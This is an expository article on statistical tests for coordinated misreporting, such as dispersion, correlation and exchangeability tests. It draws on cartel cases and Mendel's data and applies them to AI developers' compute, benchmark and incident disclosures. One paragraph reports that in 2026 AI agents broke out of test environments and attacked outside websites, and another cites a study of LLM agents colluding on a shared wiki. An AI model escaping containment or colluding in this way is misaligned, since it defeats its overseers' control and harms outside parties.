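# Detecting Coordinated Misreporting Across Several Reporters' Disclosures

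## What coordinated misreporting is and what a test can look for

Coordinated misreporting occurs when two or more parties agree to give a regulator or the public false or slanted reports of figures or events. These parties, called reporters here, may be banks quoting an interest rate, builders bidding for a contract or companies declaring how they trained an AI model. Economists and competition authorities have for decades designed statistical tests that compare such reports with one another, because reporters who have agreed on what to file tend to leave patterns that reporters working separately do not.

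Suppose five AI developers each tell a regulator how much computation they used to train their newest model. They report 4.8, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0, in units of 10^25 arithmetic operations. The companies differ in size and methods, so an official might expect the figures to vary more. The developers may have agreed on a number, or they may all have bought the same quantity of the same chips and trained for the same three months. The filings would look the same in either case, which is much of why coordinated misreporting is hard to detect.

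Developers already make three disclosures of this kind that matter here: training compute, benchmark scores and incident reports. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) for providers of general-purpose AI models give a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching, or foreseeing, 10^25 operations. The developer must state the amount to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Benchmark scores, a model's results on standard sets of test questions, appear mainly in the technical documents ("system cards") that developers publish with new models. Developers also send them to the Commission when they argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt from the stricter rules for such models. Incident reports go to governments. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill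 No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state keeps these reports out of the public record, so only officials can compare them. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

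### Three forms of coordination

Reporters can agree to submit the same number. *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, 2012) describes a case from the 1950s in which seven firms bid to supply conductor cable to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government. All seven bid $198,438.24. Firms that had worked out their prices separately would almost never match to the cent.

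Reporters can also agree to shift their honest figures by a common amount or in a common direction. In the 1980s organised crime ran a "concrete club" in New York that rigged bids on contracts above $2 million, and concrete there cost 70% more than in other American cities. Bids that all carry the same surcharge can differ from one another just as honest bids would. A price that the club did not set exposed the surcharge. For disclosures, the equivalent is an outside anchor, a measurement of the reported quantity that the suspected reporters do not control.

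Reporters can also agree to leave something out. The economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona studied auctions to supply milk to Ohio schools between 1980 and 1990, and looked at whether each dairy bid at all before looking at what it bid. According to Abrantes-Metz and Bajari's summary, some firms' decisions to bid matched too closely for chance to explain, even after allowing for everything the bidders could publicly observe. Competition authorities call this kind of omission a withheld bid. The equivalent in AI would be developers agreeing not to report a certain kind of incident, or to leave the same stage of training out of their compute totals. Omissions are hard to test for because a missing report has no value to compare, so the analyst first has to know who could have reported.

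Each of the three patterns can also arise honestly, because reports can move together for lawful reasons such as a shared method, supplier, data source or incentive. The reporting rules themselves create several such reasons. The requirement of two significant figures leaves only 90 possible entries between 1.0 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25. If five honest developers were equally likely to land on any of them, at least two would file the same figure about 11% of the time, and any bunching of the true totals raises that chance. Under the same assumption, all five would match about once in 66 million times, which is why the cable bids were so damning. The Commission also gives developers methods for estimating compute, and if one of those methods gives low estimates, every developer who uses it will report a low figure. The California Office of Emergency Services' reporting page, *California Cybersecurity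 Integration Center*, calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and standard forms make honest filings more alike as well as easier to compare.

Several reporters can also stay silent for the same reason without coordinating. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites, and quite possibly neither company had a legal duty to report this under that definition. Governor Gavin Newsom has since asked state agencies how to widen the duty to cover such events, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

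Coordination is hardest to distinguish from shared incentives. Several developers may independently choose the permitted method that makes them look best. Their figures would then all be biased in the same direction, just as they would be after an agreement, so a test that uses only the figures cannot tell the two cases apart.

### The statistical vocabulary

Most tests start from how spread out the reports are. The standard deviation measures this. Take each figure's distance from the average, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of figures, and take the square root:

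s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is one reporter's figure, x̄ is the average and n is the number of reporters. Applied to different reporters' figures at one moment, the formula gives their cross-sectional dispersion. The table shows how each form of coordination would change the filings if the five developers' true totals ranged from 2.3 to 7.3.

| Filings (× 10^25 operations) | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Standard deviation |
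|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Agreed number | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.07 |
| Agreed shift (each subtracts 1.0) | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Agreed omission (D and E file nothing) | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | – | – | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The agreed number reduces the standard deviation to a small fraction of its true value. The agreed shift does not change the standard deviation, because subtracting 1.0 from every figure also lowers the average by 1.0, so each figure stays the same distance from the average. After the omission, the remaining figures are all true and do not look strange to someone who does not know that D and E trained large models.

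Correlation measures whether two series of figures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. If developers A and B file every quarter, and B tends to be above its own average in the same quarters as A, the correlation is positive. A constant shift does not affect this measure either, but a shift that changes from quarter to quarter does. Both developers' figures then rise and fall with the size of the shift they agreed on, which adds correlation that their separate circumstances cannot explain.

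To decide whether a small spread or a high correlation is suspicious, the analyst starts with a null hypothesis, an explanation assumed until the data make it hard to believe. Here, the null hypothesis is that the reporters were honest and worked separately. The analyst then calculates how often such reporters would produce a pattern at least as extreme as the one in the data. That probability is the p-value. When it falls below a limit fixed in advance, often 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and flags the group. The false-positive rate is the share of honest groups that a test flags, and the power is the share of colluding groups that it flags.

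A 5% significance threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate only if the null hypothesis accurately describes honest reporters. It may not if the analyst overlooks a common cause or makes a mistake in building the test. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of AI programs that edited a shared wiki, gives an example of such a mistake. A plausible analysis of the edits found "highly significant collusion", with a p-value of about 0.0005, because of a subtle error in the construction of the test. After the error was corrected, the main pattern was single programs making runs of edits on their own. The programs did coordinate in places, but the original p-value did not measure that coordination.

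A test's power depends heavily on how many reporters collude and how openly. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) simulated groups of reviewers who trade favourable scores at a machine-learning conference. One algorithm detected one tactic almost perfectly with groups of about 20. Another needed about 50, and a third needed 80 or more and missed the subtler tactics even at the largest size tried. Combining the three made it possible to detect smaller groups, but the frontier AI industry has far fewer than 20 large developers, and groups that small provide little data unless each member reports many times.

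An honest group may also look like a guilty one. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) counts the groups of honest reviewers who had bid to review one another's papers, at each group size and density of mutual bidding. Where such honest groups exist, nobody can confidently identify a colluding group of the same size and density from its bids. A cartel can evade such a test by keeping its reports within the range of honest behaviour, though it gives up whatever it would have gained by going further.

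### Why a flag is not a finding

A screen is a statistical test that marks a group of reporters for investigation but does not by itself prove wrongdoing. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari compare it to medical screening, where doctors cannot afford to test every patient thoroughly for a rare disease, so they use a cheap, fallible test to choose the few who get the expensive one. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), competition authorities use screens to open or rank cases, and only rarely as sufficient proof of a breach.

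Arithmetic supports the caution. Take 1,000 groups of reporters, of which 1 in 50 colludes, and a test with a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 20 colluding groups the test flags 16. Of the 980 honest groups it flags 49. That makes 65 flags, of which 16 are right: about one in four. In general, with b for the share of groups that collude (the base rate), P for power and F for the false-positive rate,

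share of flags that are right = bP / [bP + (1 − b)F]

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the test flags 5% of honest groups, not that a flagged group is 95% likely to be guilty. When honest groups vastly outnumber colluding ones, even a small share of them is larger than the number of guilty groups. A flag still raises the chance of collusion, here from 2% to about 25%. A clean result is informative too, since only 4 of the 935 unflagged groups are colluding.

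Even if a test caught every colluding group, only 29% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising power, and the base rate matters as much as either, as the next table shows for a test with 80% power.

| Groups that collude | Flags that are right, at a 5% false-positive rate | Flags that are right, at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% |
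| 1 in 50 | 25% | 62% |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 29% |

Nobody knows which row AI developers belong in. Even for ordinary cartels the base rate is a guess, because the successful ones stay hidden.

Real screens have performed more like the pessimistic rows. In the 1970s the US Justice Department set up a unit to investigate identical bids in government purchasing, and in six years it uncovered no conspiracies. In the late 1990s economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the other US competition authority, searched for industries whose prices rose while output did not. According to Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, the screen flagged 600 industries, the economists looked into 25, and they found a benign reason for the price rises in all but 3. South Korea's bid-rigging tool gave so many high scores that officials struggled to choose among them. The authority did better with the tool after improving it,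 and the OECD counts 16 sanctioned cases between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them from 2018 onwards. Screens have also given correct warnings, as some did with Libor, the interest rate that banks once set through their own quotes. None of these episodes gives an actual false-positive rate, because nobody established which of the uninvestigated industries were honest.

One remedy is to require more than one flag. *The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2025) shows that running several screens can reduce false positives. In the example above, suppose a second test has the same power and false-positive rate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 13 of the 20 colluding groups would then fail both tests, along with 2 or 3 of the 980 honest ones, so 84% of the groups flagged by both would be colluding. However, power would drop from 80% to 64%.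 The gain also depends on the two tests making independent mistakes. Five developers who honestly use the same estimating method may fail both a test of spread and a test of correlation for that reason, and the second flag then adds almost no information. A second test is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as a cloud company's own record of the chips that each developer rented.

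## The mathematics of reports that lie too close together

Before an analyst can call a set of reports too close together, they need a figure for how far apart honest reports would lie. The simplest case is several reporters who all describe the same quantity, such as eight laboratories that each measure one AI model's score on one benchmark. Reporter i's figure is then the sum of four parts:

xᵢ = T + c + bᵢ + eᵢ

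T is the truth. The shift c is common to every report, whether the reporters agreed on it or merely share a method that overestimates or underestimates T. The term bᵢ is reporter i's own bias, such as a laboratory's habit of wording questions in a way that helps the model. The term eᵢ is noise, which would change if the reporter repeated the measurement.

Each developer that discloses training compute has its own true value, so T becomes Tᵢ. The analyst can predict each figure from known factors, such as the developer's spending on chips, and test the residuals, which are the reports minus the predictions. Or the analyst can include the differences between true values in the spread expected of honest reports. Either way, the test requires a number for that spread.

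### The low-dispersion test

One round of reports is not enough to separate reporter i's bias bᵢ from the noise eᵢ, so the test uses their sum, uᵢ = bᵢ + eᵢ. Under the null hypothesis, the uᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ.

T and c are the same in every report, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts the average: xᵢ − x̄ = uᵢ − ū. Dividing by σ turns each uᵢ into a standard normal value zᵢ, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the squares of k independent standard normal values follows, by definition, a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. Here there are n values, but the analyst measures their distance from their own average and not from zero, and that uses up one degree of freedom:

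Σzᵢ² = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² + n·z̄²

To see why exactly one disappears, treat the n values as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Rotate the axes until one of them points in the direction in which all the values rise together. A rotation does not change the point's distance from the origin, and the new coordinates are still independent standard normal values. The coordinate on the special axis is √n·z̄, whose square is the last term above. The squares of the other n − 1 coordinates therefore add up to Σ(zᵢ − z̄)², and so

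(n − 1)s² / σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

This statistic equals n − 1 on average. A value far below that suggests the reports lie too close together, so the p-value here is the probability of a value at least as low.

Suppose the eight laboratories' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the analyst believes from earlier rounds that σ is 4. The statistic is 7 × 1.5² / 4² = 0.98, while its average for honest reporters is 7. Honest reporters would produce a value that low about 5 times in 1,000, so the test flags the group at any usual threshold.

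Now suppose that all eight laboratories have started using the same scoring software, which removes one source of disagreement, and σ is really 2. The same reports now give a statistic of 7 × 1.5² / 2² = 3.94, and honest reporters would produce a value that low about 21% of the time. The analyst has no reason for suspicion, because the case against the laboratories depended entirely on assuming that σ was 4.

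The test is also weaker for small groups. At a 5% threshold, it flags three reporters only if their standard deviation is below 23% of σ. The limit is 42% for five reporters, 56% for eight, and 73% for twenty. A small group of colluders can therefore remove much of the natural spread from their figures without being flagged.

### Why a common cause looks like collusion

A common cause, such as the scoring software, usually makes the reports correlated. Each uᵢ can be split into a part g that all reporters share and a part hᵢ that belongs to reporter i alone. If g accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance σ², then any two reports have a correlation of ρ. Subtracting the average cancels g, just as it cancelled T and c, and leaves only the hᵢ. The expected value of s² is therefore the variance of the hᵢ, σ²(1 − ρ), instead of σ².

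*Evidential Value in ANOVA Results in Favor of Fabrication* (2013), a paper on detecting fabricated research data, proves that (n − 1)s² / [σ²(1 − ρ)] exactly follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom when every pair of values has the same correlation ρ. With σ = 4 and ρ = 0.75, the remaining variance is 16 × 0.25 = 4, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the p-value is again 0.21. The table gives the probability that eight honest laboratories would show a standard deviation of 1.5 or less at several levels of true noise.

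| True noise after common causes | Correlation with the same effect, if each report alone has a noise of 4 | Probability of a standard deviation of 1.5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

An analyst who ignores the correlation between honest reports will flag far more honest groups than intended. With eight reporters and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the real rate to 26%, and a correlation of 0.75 raises it to 72%. The test also has 72% power against eight colluders who halve the natural spread of their figures. The rates are equal because halving the spread has the same effect on s² as a correlation of 0.75 between honest reports, so no threshold on s² can separate these colluders from honest groups with that correlation.

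One round of reports is not enough to estimate ρ and correct for it. *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021) shows that the variance and the correlation affect the deviations from the average only through a single product, so a small product can result from low variance or high correlation. To separate the two, the analyst needs several rounds of reports from the same reporters, and can then also examine how pairs of reporters move together over time.

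Statisticians have long known about this weakness. Walsh, in *Concerning the Effect of Intraclass Correlation on Certain Significance Tests*, studied the same equal-correlation arrangement because researchers often apply tests designed for independent values to values that are only roughly independent. Real groups seldom fit this arrangement. Two laboratories may share software while the rest do not, or one may be much noisier than the others. According to *Gram Charlier and Edgeworth expansion for sample variance* (2018), s² in such cases generally no longer follows a chi-square distribution at all, so the analyst has to approximate its distribution.

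### Shifts and omissions that leave no trace

The cancellation that makes the test work also lets colluders evade it. If every reporter adds the same shift d, of any size, the standard deviation stays the same, as it did in the earlier table, because (xᵢ + d) − (x̄ + d) = xᵢ − x̄.

No test that uses only the reports can solve the problem either. Compare a world in which the truth T is 40 and the reporters have agreed to add c = 10 with a world in which T is 50 and everyone is honest, so c = 0. The reports depend on T and c only through their sum, which is 50 in both worlds. Every possible set of reports is therefore equally likely in both, and any rule for flagging groups will flag them equally often. The rule's power in the first world thus equals its false-positive rate in the second. Repeating the reports every quarter does not help by itself, since the truth may have moved by the same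 amounts as the shift.

An outside anchor makes it possible to estimate the shift shared by the reports. Suppose the anchor's value A equals T plus an error with standard deviation σ_A. The reports' average minus A then estimates the shift, and for independent reports its standard error is √(σ²/n + σ_A²). If the eight laboratories average 50, with σ = 4, and an auditor who runs the same benchmark gets 44, with an error standard deviation of 2, the standard error is √(16/8 + 4) = 2.45. The gap of 6 is therefore 2.45 standard errors. Honest, independent reporters would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time.

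Correlation weakens this test as well, though in the opposite way. Correlated errors do not fully average out, so the variance of the average grows from σ²/n to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. At ρ = 0.75, the eight laboratories' average is barely more precise than one laboratory's figure. The standard error of the gap rises to 4.06, and a gap of 6 or more would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Even a gap too large for chance would establish only that the reports share an error. Other evidence would be needed to determine whether the laboratories agreed on the error or took it from the same software.

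The proof covers only a shift that is the same for everyone. If only four of the eight laboratories add 6 points, the group splits into two clusters and the expected standard deviation rises from 4 to about 5.1, so a test for low dispersion becomes less likely to flag them. If developers agree to understate their compute by 20% each, the spread of their figures also falls by 20%, which is too little for a test on eight reporters to flag regularly. On a logarithmic scale, where a percentage change becomes a constant subtraction, the spread does not change.

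The test also misses agreed omissions. When D and E, who had trained the largest models, filed nothing in the earlier example, the other three totals had a standard deviation of 1.3. If an official knows that such totals normally have a standard deviation of 1.9, the statistic for the three filings is 0.95 on 2 degrees of freedom, and honest reporters would produce a value that low 38% of the time. The omission narrowed the spread because the missing figures were the two highest, but it also left fewer reports to judge the spread by. If all five agree to leave the same stage of training out of their totals, the totals only shift downward, and the proof above applies. If all of them conceal an incident, there are no figures to test.

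### Fisher's test and Mendel's peas

The test goes back at least to Ronald Fisher's textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), where he used the chi-square distribution to check whether the variance of a set of values agreed with theory. Researchers usually looked for chi-square values that were too large, and some took a tiny one as proof of an excellent fit. Fisher warned that a value far below the expected range disproves the hypothesis as definitely as one far above it.

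An earlier chapter of the textbook includes a case in which the fault probably lay in the laboratory. Fisher examined 100 counts of bacteria in sugar refinery products, each based on six plates. Theory predicts how much the number of colonies should vary from plate to plate if the bacteria are randomly spread and the colonies do not interfere with one another's growth. In about 45% of the counts, the plates varied abnormally little. Fisher treated such comparisons as a check on the technique and the growing medium, and did not suggest that anyone had invented the numbers.

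In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, Fisher (1936) made the famous accusation that Gregor Mendel's results were too close to his theory. Mendel, an Augustinian monk, crossed garden peas in the 1850s and 1860s and worked out the basic laws of inheritance from the results. His theory predicts fixed ratios, such as three round seeds to one wrinkled seed among the offspring of hybrids. It therefore gives the expected proportion, which analysts of disclosures usually have to guess. In one experiment Mendel classified 7,324 seeds. The theory predicts 5,493 round ones, with a standard deviation of √(7,324 × ¾ × ¼) = 37. Mendel counted 5,474, about half a standard deviation away.

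One result close to theory means little, so Fisher combined the departures from theory in all of Mendel's experiments. He divided each departure by its expected size, squared it and added up the results. The sum should have been about 84, the number of degrees of freedom, but it was 41.6. Fisher put the probability of results at least that close to theory at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and found an even smaller probability, 2 in 100,000.

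Mendel's results were about 70% as far from theory as expected by chance. With eight reporters, the same shortfall in spread would give a p-value of 0.16. Fisher could detect it because he had 84 degrees of freedom instead of 7, and because the theory fixed σ.

Fisher also found that some of Mendel's results were close to a wrong prediction. To find out which plants carried a hidden trait, Mendel grew ten offspring from each and looked for the trait. A carrier has a (¾)¹⁰ chance, about 5.6%, of producing ten offspring without it, so Mendel should have mistaken some carriers for non-carriers and found about 377 carriers among 600 plants. He reported 399, close to the 400 his theory predicted without this correction. Fisher calculated that chance would produce a deviation this large in that direction once in 29 trials. The results of a later experiment with 473 plants deviated in the same direction,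 and for the two experiments together he put the chance at one in 444. Closeness to a wrong prediction is more suspicious than closeness to a right one, because a careful or low-noise method would have produced results close to the right one.

Fisher concluded that most of the data had been "falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and suspected an assistant rather than Mendel. Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, traces the observation further back, to the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, who noticed the close fit in 1901. He put the odds against it at 16 to 1 for the simplest crosses and 20 to 1 for the most complicated one. His main complaint was that Mendel had sorted peas that vary continuously into just two categories. A public controversy began only in the 1960s.

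Since then, scientists have argued mainly about the assumptions behind the calculation. Pires and Branco accept Fisher's arithmetic but drop the assumption that Mendel published all his experiments, or a random selection of them. In their model, Mendel repeats any experiment whose p-value is below some limit and reports the better of the two results. A limit of about 0.2 fits the data best, and under that rule roughly one simulated set of experiments in three comes as close to theory as Mendel's did. Such a mild habit could therefore produce the anomaly without invented data, but the model doesn't show that Mendel had it. He described repeating one experiment, but published both results, and he mentioned other experiments without giving figures. If each reporter in a group discarded odd-looking results without saying so, their figures would also vary less, even if they had not coordinated.

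Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, deny that Mendel's results are anomalous. Mendel gave the counts for four plants as examples of extreme variation, such as one with 43 round seeds and only 2 wrinkled ones. Earlier analysts had merged these plants into the totals. Ellis and colleagues counted them separately and got a sum of 86 to 91, depending on how they treated one experiment, against an expected 88. This argument is weaker than it looks because, by the ordinary formula, the four plants contribute about 41 to the sum, nearly all of the increase over the 48.9 that an earlier analysis had found. Mendel chose them as extremes from more than 500 plants, so they are poor evidence of how much his results varied in general. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and note that the ten plants per experiment that earlier analysts counted separately were not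 a random sample either.

Pea geneticists still disagree about why Mendel's ratios fit theory so closely. According to *Mendel*, a review of the field, the geneticist Weeden compared them with ratios that other researchers have published since 1927. The later ratios were not unusually close to theory, so the cause was not a peculiarity of pea reproduction. Weeden found Mendel's fit most suspicious for traits that are hard to classify by eye, and favoured biased scoring, falsification by an assistant, or both as the explanation.

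Ellis and colleagues also question whether the results are independent. Mendel may have studied plant height and pod shape in the same 100 plants, and the genes for the two traits probably lie close together, so most plants that carried one hidden trait would also have carried the other. Adding the two results would then count much of the same chance variation twice. This hardly matters for this pair, because the two results together contribute only about 2 to the sum, roughly what chance predicts. Overlap throughout the experiments would matter more. If each of the 84 comparisons exactly duplicated one other, only 42 would be independent, and the probability of a fit this close would rise from a few in 100,000 to about 1 in 400.

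## The mathematics of independence between reporters

With several rounds of reports from the same reporters, an analyst can check whether one reporter's errors predict another's, which the low-dispersion test cannot do. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out what honest reports should look like in that case. They studied builders bidding for public contracts that go to the lowest bidder. Each builder knows its own costs but not its rivals'. Some facts are public, such as each builder's distance from the site and its backlog of other work.

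Bajari and Ye list five conditions that the bids must meet if the builders compete. Two of them compare builders with one another and can serve as tests. Conditional independence means that one builder's bid gives no information about another's once the analyst has accounted for the public facts. Exchangeability means that a builder's bid depends on its rivals' circumstances and not on who the rivals are. Bajari and Ye also proved that bids meeting all five conditions could always have come from honest competition. Bids that fail a condition do not fit the competitive model, but a cartel's bids may still meet all five.

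### Testing conditional independence

Write z for everything publicly known about the reporters in a given round. Conditional independence then means that, for any two reporters A and B,

P(x_A, x_B | z) = P(x_A | z) · P(x_B | z)

Suppose that five AI developers report their training compute every quarter, and that the only relevant public fact is each one's spending on chips. The analyst first fits a regression for each developer,

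xᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢkᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

where xᵢₜ is developer i's report in quarter t, kᵢₜ is its spending, and the coefficients αᵢ and βᵢ are chosen to make the sum of the squared residuals eᵢₜ as small as possible. The analyst then lines up the residuals of A and B over all the quarters in which both reported, and calculates their correlation r.

Even unrelated residuals will show some correlation by chance. To judge whether r is too large, Bajari and Ye use a formula that Ronald Fisher devised:

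Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

If the true correlation is zero and the pair has n reports in common, Z√(n − 3) approximately follows the standard normal distribution. With 20 shared reports and r = 0.5, Z is 0.55 and the statistic is 2.26. Independent reporters would produce a value at least that far from zero about 2.4% of the time.

But five developers form ten pairs, and if the analyst tests each at a 5% threshold, the chance of flagging at least one honest pair is about 40%. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of pairs, which makes collusion harder to detect. The table shows how strongly two reporters' residuals must correlate before the test flags them.

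| Shared reports | Smallest correlation flagged, testing one pair | Smallest correlation flagged, testing ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

With two years of quarterly reports, the test would detect only reports that nearly copy each other, while with thousands of reports it would flag correlations too weak to matter. Bajari and Ye therefore advise analysts to consider the size of a correlation as well as its p-value, and to worry more about a correlation of 0.8 than one of 0.2.

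A negative correlation can also be a sign of collusion. When one member of a cartel bids low to win, its partner has to bid high, so their residuals move in opposite directions. Two developers who took turns publishing the best benchmark score would produce the same pattern.

Like the low-dispersion test, this one misses a constant shift, because the regression absorbs it into αᵢ. A varying shift appears in the residuals, but so do legitimate changes that affect every reporter, such as a new official method for estimating compute. Bajari and Ye remove such effects by giving each contract its own term in the regression, which works much like subtracting the contract's average.

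That correction has two drawbacks in a small group. It removes any shift that all the reporters share, including one they agree on anew each quarter. It also makes each round's residuals add up to about zero, so when one is high the others tend to be low. Among n honest and equally noisy reporters, every pair therefore has a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five reporters and −0.5 for three. An analyst who expects zero would flag too many honest pairs for negative correlation and miss some colluding pairs whose correlation is positive.

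The greatest danger is a factor that the reporters know and the analyst does not. In Bajari and Ye's example, two builders always use the same subcontractor's quote and a third does not, so the two builders' residuals move together even though they have never spoken. Two developers who rely on the same consultancy to estimate their compute would look coordinated for the same reason. Bajari and Ye found many suspicious pairs in their own data on road contracts until, on contractors' advice, they accounted for each firm's experience in the state.

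### Testing exchangeability

The second condition is that a reporter reacts in the same way to any peer in the same position. A builder should bid lower when a rival is close to the site, because that rival can do the work cheaply. If the builders compete, it should not matter which rival is close. A cartel member may bid low when the nearby firm is outside the cartel but higher when it is a partner.

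To test this, the analyst regresses each builder's bids on its own and every rival's distance from the site. Exchangeability requires the coefficients on the rivals' distances to be equal. It also requires any two builders to react alike to their own circumstances, apart from lasting differences in efficiency, which the analyst can allow for with a separate term for each builder.

An honest compute total should not depend on rivals once the analyst has accounted for the developer's own resources, so the analyst can test whether every rival's coefficient is zero, a stricter condition than exchangeability. Exchangeability is more useful for disclosures that leave developers some discretion, such as which benchmark results to publish. A developer may be keener to present itself well after a rival releases a strong model, but its reaction should be the same whichever rival it was.

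Suppose an evaluator reruns the benchmarks that developer A publishes, and the analyst studies the gap between A's scores and the evaluator's. The analyst fits the gaps twice, once with a separate coefficient for the strength of each of four rivals' models and once with a single coefficient for all four. The single coefficient always fits at least slightly worse. The F-statistic measures whether it fits worse than chance would explain:

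F = [(S_C − S_U) / q] / [S_U / (T − m)]

The test statistic is F = [(S_C − S_U)/q] / [S_U/(T − m)], where S_U and S_C are the sums of squared residuals with separate coefficients and with a single one, q is the number of equalities imposed, T is the number of observations, and m is the number of coefficients in the regression with separate coefficients. With 51 observations and 6 coefficients, making four coefficients equal imposes 3 equalities. If the sum of squares rises from 90 to 110, F is 3.33, and an honest developer would produce a value at least that high about 3% of the time. A developer that published once a quarter would take almost 13 years to supply 51 observations.

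A flag here may also have an innocent explanation. For example, Developer A may react more to B than to C because A and B sell to the same customers. As with the first condition, the analyst needs to know the industry well enough to list the legitimate reasons for such differences.

Both tests also need the reporters' circumstances to vary. Bajari and Ye proved that if the public facts never change, a cartel that includes only some of the bidders can produce the same bids as honest competition. When circumstances vary, bidders outside the cartel still meet both conditions among themselves. An analyst may therefore be able to identify the cartel's members as well as detect the cartel, provided that its members are careless.

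### Colluders who pass both tests

Bajari and Ye concede in a footnote that a clever cartel could satisfy both conditions. If every builder works out its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount, all the coefficients and residuals rise by 10%. The correlations stay at zero, and the builders still treat their rivals alike. In 2003 Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had satisfied both conditions, but *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) documents a Swiss one that largely did.

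Schurter (2023), in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*, studies auctions in which the highest sealed bid wins and some bidders agree that only the one among them who values the goods most will try to win. The others submit bids for show. If every colluder bids as though it were seriously competing against the outsiders, tests of independence and exchangeability flag colluders no more often than they flag honest bidders, and the bids alone are not enough to identify the colluders.

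Schurter illustrates this with three bidders, two of whom are under suspicion and never bid more than 0.50. Two explanations fit their bids perfectly. They could be competing and bidding 60% of what the goods are worth to them, which is at most 0.83, or colluding and bidding half of what the goods are worth to them, which is at most 1.

A fourth bidder then enters for reasons unrelated to what the goods are worth to the others, and the highest bids rise to 0.67. An analyst who assumes competition must conclude that the two suspects now value the goods at up to 0.93. The competitive explanation fails because nothing about the goods has changed. An analyst who assumes collusion infers a maximum value of 1 both before and after the entry.

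Schurter's test compares each bidder with itself, rather than with other bidders, as the strength of the competition varies. The variation must come from outside, for instance when a seller changes the reserve price (the lowest price it will accept) or the list of firms allowed to bid. If the valuations needed to explain a firm's bids as competitive vary with the reserve price, the firm is not bidding competitively.

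This robustness requires a lot of data. Schurter simulated two colluders facing one honest bidder, with a nominal false-positive rate of 10%. The test flagged a colluder 9% of the time with 200 auctions, 20% with 500 and 33% with 1,000. Even an analyst who could see the exact valuations implied by competition would have flagged a colluder only 41% of the time with 1,000 auctions.

Schurter then applied the test to timber licences that British Columbia auctioned between 1996 and 2000. Of the 18 most active firms, four failed at a 5% threshold adjusted for the number of firms tested, and he estimated that collusion had cut revenue at a typical auction by 6.6%. The finding depends heavily on his decision to use only the auctions in which a firm had bid, which he made because he did not know why firms stayed out of the rest. None of the 18 failed a version of the test that also used the auctions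 they stayed out of.

Regulators could create outside variation for disclosures by announcing in advance which randomly chosen filings they will check against cloud providers' records. They could then see whether the developers' residuals change. Honest developers' residuals should not change, so a change would expose misreporting, though a developer acting alone might react in the same way as one in a cartel.

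### Reading one reporter at a time

Unlike independence tests, many audits examine each reporter separately to check whether its figures look normal. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that such audits cannot detect collusion that changes only the reporters' joint behaviour. If each reporter's own record has the same probability distribution as it would under honest reporting, any test that examines one record at a time has power equal to its false-positive rate.

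The proof works like the earlier one about shifts. A's record has the same probability distribution whether the reporters are honest or colluding, so a rule based only on that record flags A equally often in both cases. Collecting more of A's records does not help, because the longer record also has the same distribution in both cases. An outside anchor does not help either if the analyst compares it with one reporter at a time, because A's errors have their usual size and frequency and are unusual only in their timing relative to B's.

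In simulated auctions with 20,000 rounds, a set of single-bidder tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% flagged 2% of the strongest colluders, while a test of pairs of bidders on the same data flagged all of them. Xu and colleagues also calculate that the collusion can be profitable, so the theorem covers more than harmless coincidences.

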